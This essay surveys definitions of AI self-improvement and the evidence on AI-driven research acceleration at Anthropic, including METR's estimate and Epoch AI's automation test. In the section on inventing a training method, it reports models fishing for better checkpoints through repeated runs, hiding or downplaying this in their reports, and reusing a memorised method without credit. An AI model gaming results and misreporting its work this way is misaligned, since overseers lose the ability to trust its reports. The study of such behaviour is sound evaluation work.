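Christiano's measure leaves out whether one project could pull ahead. In a passage that Cunningham quotes, Christiano had introduced fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, and slow takeoff as an acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. But his measure uses world output, which could double in a year because of one company or ten thousand. Yudkowsky later objected that output might not give any warning either, since he expected growth to stay ordinary until an AI killed everyone.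 The measure also cannot be applied to a single laboratory, where the first signs of self-improvement would presumably appear.

### Taking the people away

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed three thresholds on the blog Planned Obsolescence in April 2026. Each depends on how progress in a field would change if the people or the machines vanished. Let *T* be the rate of progress with both, *M* the rate with machines alone and *H* the rate with people alone.

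- *Adequacy* is the first point at which *M* is above zero, so machines can make at least some progress by themselves.
- *Parity* is the first point at which *M* is greater than *H*, so losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy* is the first point at which *M* is greater than *T*, so people only get in the way.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors enormously increase harvests but would sit idle without people. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person paired with a chess program can do no better than accept every move it chooses. As recently as 2015, Yampolskiy cited chess as a game in which mixed teams of people and computers did very well.

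AI may reach parity earlier than the word implies. Suppose a laboratory relies so heavily on AI that its people alone could make only 10% of its current progress. An AI that could make 11% alone would have reached parity, even though losing the people would cut progress by 89%. Earlier in the year, Cotra had used a stricter standard for "full automation", under which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter.

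She doubted that AI research had reached even adequacy, and she expected agents to get stuck within weeks if they took over all of it. But she said she would not be totally shocked to learn that it had already reached that milestone. It would go unnoticed, because nobody would hand over research to AI that could only just do it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares AI with the best human employees instead of imagining a laboratory without human employees. Its *superhuman coder* can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Its *superhuman AI researcher* can do the whole job of the best human researcher and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. Cunningham quotes a December 2025 version that requires 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents.

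Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used a simpler threshold in *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026. They defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote, "We are not there yet." In his newsletter the same month, *Import AI 460*, Clark, one of the company's founders, called the fully autonomous kind "maximalist". He also allowed a "more prosaic version", in which AI laboratories' own productivity speeds up and the gains compound.

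### One laboratory, several verdicts

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI writes four-fifths of the code and runs most of the experiments, while people choose what to investigate and decide which results to believe. Each new model speeds up the work on the next. Progress would slow to 60% of its present rate without the AI and stop within weeks without the people.

| Definition | Does the laboratory meet it? |
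|---|---|
| Direct self-improvement (Yampolskiy) | No |
| Indirect self-improvement (Yampolskiy) | Yes, or at least the limited version he saw in 2015 |
| Fast takeoff (Christiano) | Impossible to say, because it concerns the world economy |
| Adequacy, parity and supremacy (Cotra) | No |
| Superhuman coder (AI Futures Project) | Only if the AI can do every coding task the best engineer can |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | No |
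| "Maximalist" self-improvement (Clark) | No |
| "Prosaic" self-improvement (Clark) | Yes |

In 2026, Anthropic's article described a company much like the one in the example and concluded that it had not achieved recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on how the term had spread, says that OpenAI reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant the maximalist version and OpenAI the prosaic one. *RSI Is the New AGI* also quotes sceptics who thought AI that writes code on request was a long way from AI that manages the whole effort. One of them, Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett, expected shortages of data and computing power to get in the way.

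A single threshold also hides gradual change. Epoch AI has tried dividing the research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rating how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. This would show steady progress even in a laboratory that still failed nearly every test in the table. But the ratings are judgements, and adding them up would require knowing how much each task matters.

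The larger problem is that the amount of work AI does alone is a poor guide to how fast research goes. If people still need a tenth of the original time to choose questions and check results, the laboratory can become at most ten times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into this limit, since its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude, the company's AI, produced it. An AI that took twenty years to build its successor with no help would meet the maximalist definition, but Yudkowsky would not have called that a FOOM.

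### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic reported that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measured the quantity of code and not its quality.

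Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, tried to estimate how eight times as much code affects research output. If the code was as good and as concise as before, all his models implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. Some colleagues disagreed, and the assumption about the code is a large one, since AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job.

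Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the latest model as without any AI. The company suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower. Answers to such surveys depend on what respondents think is being measured. In a METR survey (2026), respondents said AI made them about three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

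Even an accurate answer would not give the speed-up for the whole company, because researchers who work four times as fast still have to share computers for their experiments. One model of the software intelligence explosion gives labour one-third of the weight in research and computing power two-thirds. With those weights, four times the labour speeds up research by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

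### Measuring the acceleration

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had a better opportunity to measure the speed-up when Anthropic let it examine internal data. METR took no payment for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

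The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

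METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

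Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result is considerably better evidence than a company's own word, but it relies on a guess about causes and on an index whose points may not be equally hard to gain.

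### Taking the AI away

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's progress would slow down if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers. METR's figures allow a rough version of the same test for Anthropic. Its pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for about 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, a slowdown of 0.72/1.9, or about 38%. The ends of the confidence interval give 27% and 51%, and the estimate that includes other developers gives 23%.

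This is closer to giving the researchers last year's AI than to giving them none, because they already had some help from AI earlier. Taking away all AI help would slow them further. Even so, the effect is much larger than the one-month delay per doubling that Yudkowsky guessed for Intel. On this evidence, the feedback at Anthropic is more than the "small fractional effects" he contrasted with strong recursion.

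The test still has the weakness revealed by Jed's account of Intel, that a laboratory can depend heavily on its AI without gaining nearly as much from a better one if people or experiments become the bottleneck. The test also leaves out Tyler's larger loop, since Anthropic's researchers use papers, software and chips that others produced with AI's help. And a single jump in pace could be like the friend's first bond. Sustained feedback requires the faster research to keep producing models that speed up research again, and a year of data is too little to establish that.

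The uncertainty has already mattered in practice. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A private version said the true figure was plausibly above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

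An estimate that ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether a company has just passed 2, so a company that waits for certainty before acting on such a warning may act too late.

### Inventing a training method without help

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of the opposite case, in which AI has to do the research without people. The testers asked two models to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

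GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. However, its method made training much slower, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. The gain also seemed to come from copying existing techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced nothing useful.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a higher score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of a model. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report entirely. In a laboratory without people, later research would build on such results.

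Lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of the human method. Astra did best by partly rebuilding it, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and a model that the testers gave the paper to didn't match it either.

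This test covered one task and a handful of models, and many human researchers would also fail to invent a method as good as a published one. Anthropic reported a much better result on an open problem in AI safety, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible. Claude-based agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer well to full-sized models. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is more cautious, based on early evidence from two case studies. It argues that the usual benchmarks cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

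Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude's suggestion against the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the AI because it includes only human mistakes. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won about 20% of the time.

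Together, these results fit the imaginary laboratory fairly well. Removing the AI would slow research considerably, but removing the people would probably harm it much more. AI research in late 2026 therefore shows signs of prosaic self-improvement but is still well short of parity.

### Thirty terms, few of them shared

Much of this vocabulary is very recent. Cunningham compiled 28 publications, from Good in 1965 to Clark in June 2026, that define self-improvement or the growth it might cause. They contain about thirty terms, depending on how one counts pairs such as slow and fast takeoff. Only seven appear in more than one publication: "singularity", "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth", "software intelligence explosion", ASARA (AI that can automate AI research) and SAR (superhuman AI researcher). ASARA and SAR each appear in two publications that share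 an author.

Writers have defined recursive self-improvement in different ways. Yudkowsky's 2007 entry attributes it to an AI designed to understand and modify itself. Davidson and colleagues in 2026 describe it as a feedback loop among AI systems that grow more capable of designing and improving themselves. For Favaro and Clark, it begins only when an AI can build its successor without help. None of these definitions covers "strong, sustained recursion" or "insufficiently recursive", the phrases that caused most of the trouble in December 2008.

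The list shows who used a word first, but not who learned from whom. Yampolskiy drew on the earlier arguments, since he cites Yudkowsky on cascades, cycles and insight and sets out Mahoney's formal model. Christiano and Yudkowsky later argued at length over the definition of slow takeoff. Anthropic's article uses Yudkowsky's phrase without mentioning him, and its definition is closer to Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines.

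Cotra's thresholds resemble the question about Intel's engineers, because both involve imagining that something is taken away and asking how much progress would slow. They may not have come from it, since her post on Planned Obsolescence doesn't mention the 2008 debate and people in many fields ask what would happen if they lost a worker or a machine. Clark's prosaic version also resembles Tyler's view that people and computers were already improving themselves together, but Clark could easily have reached it by watching his own company.
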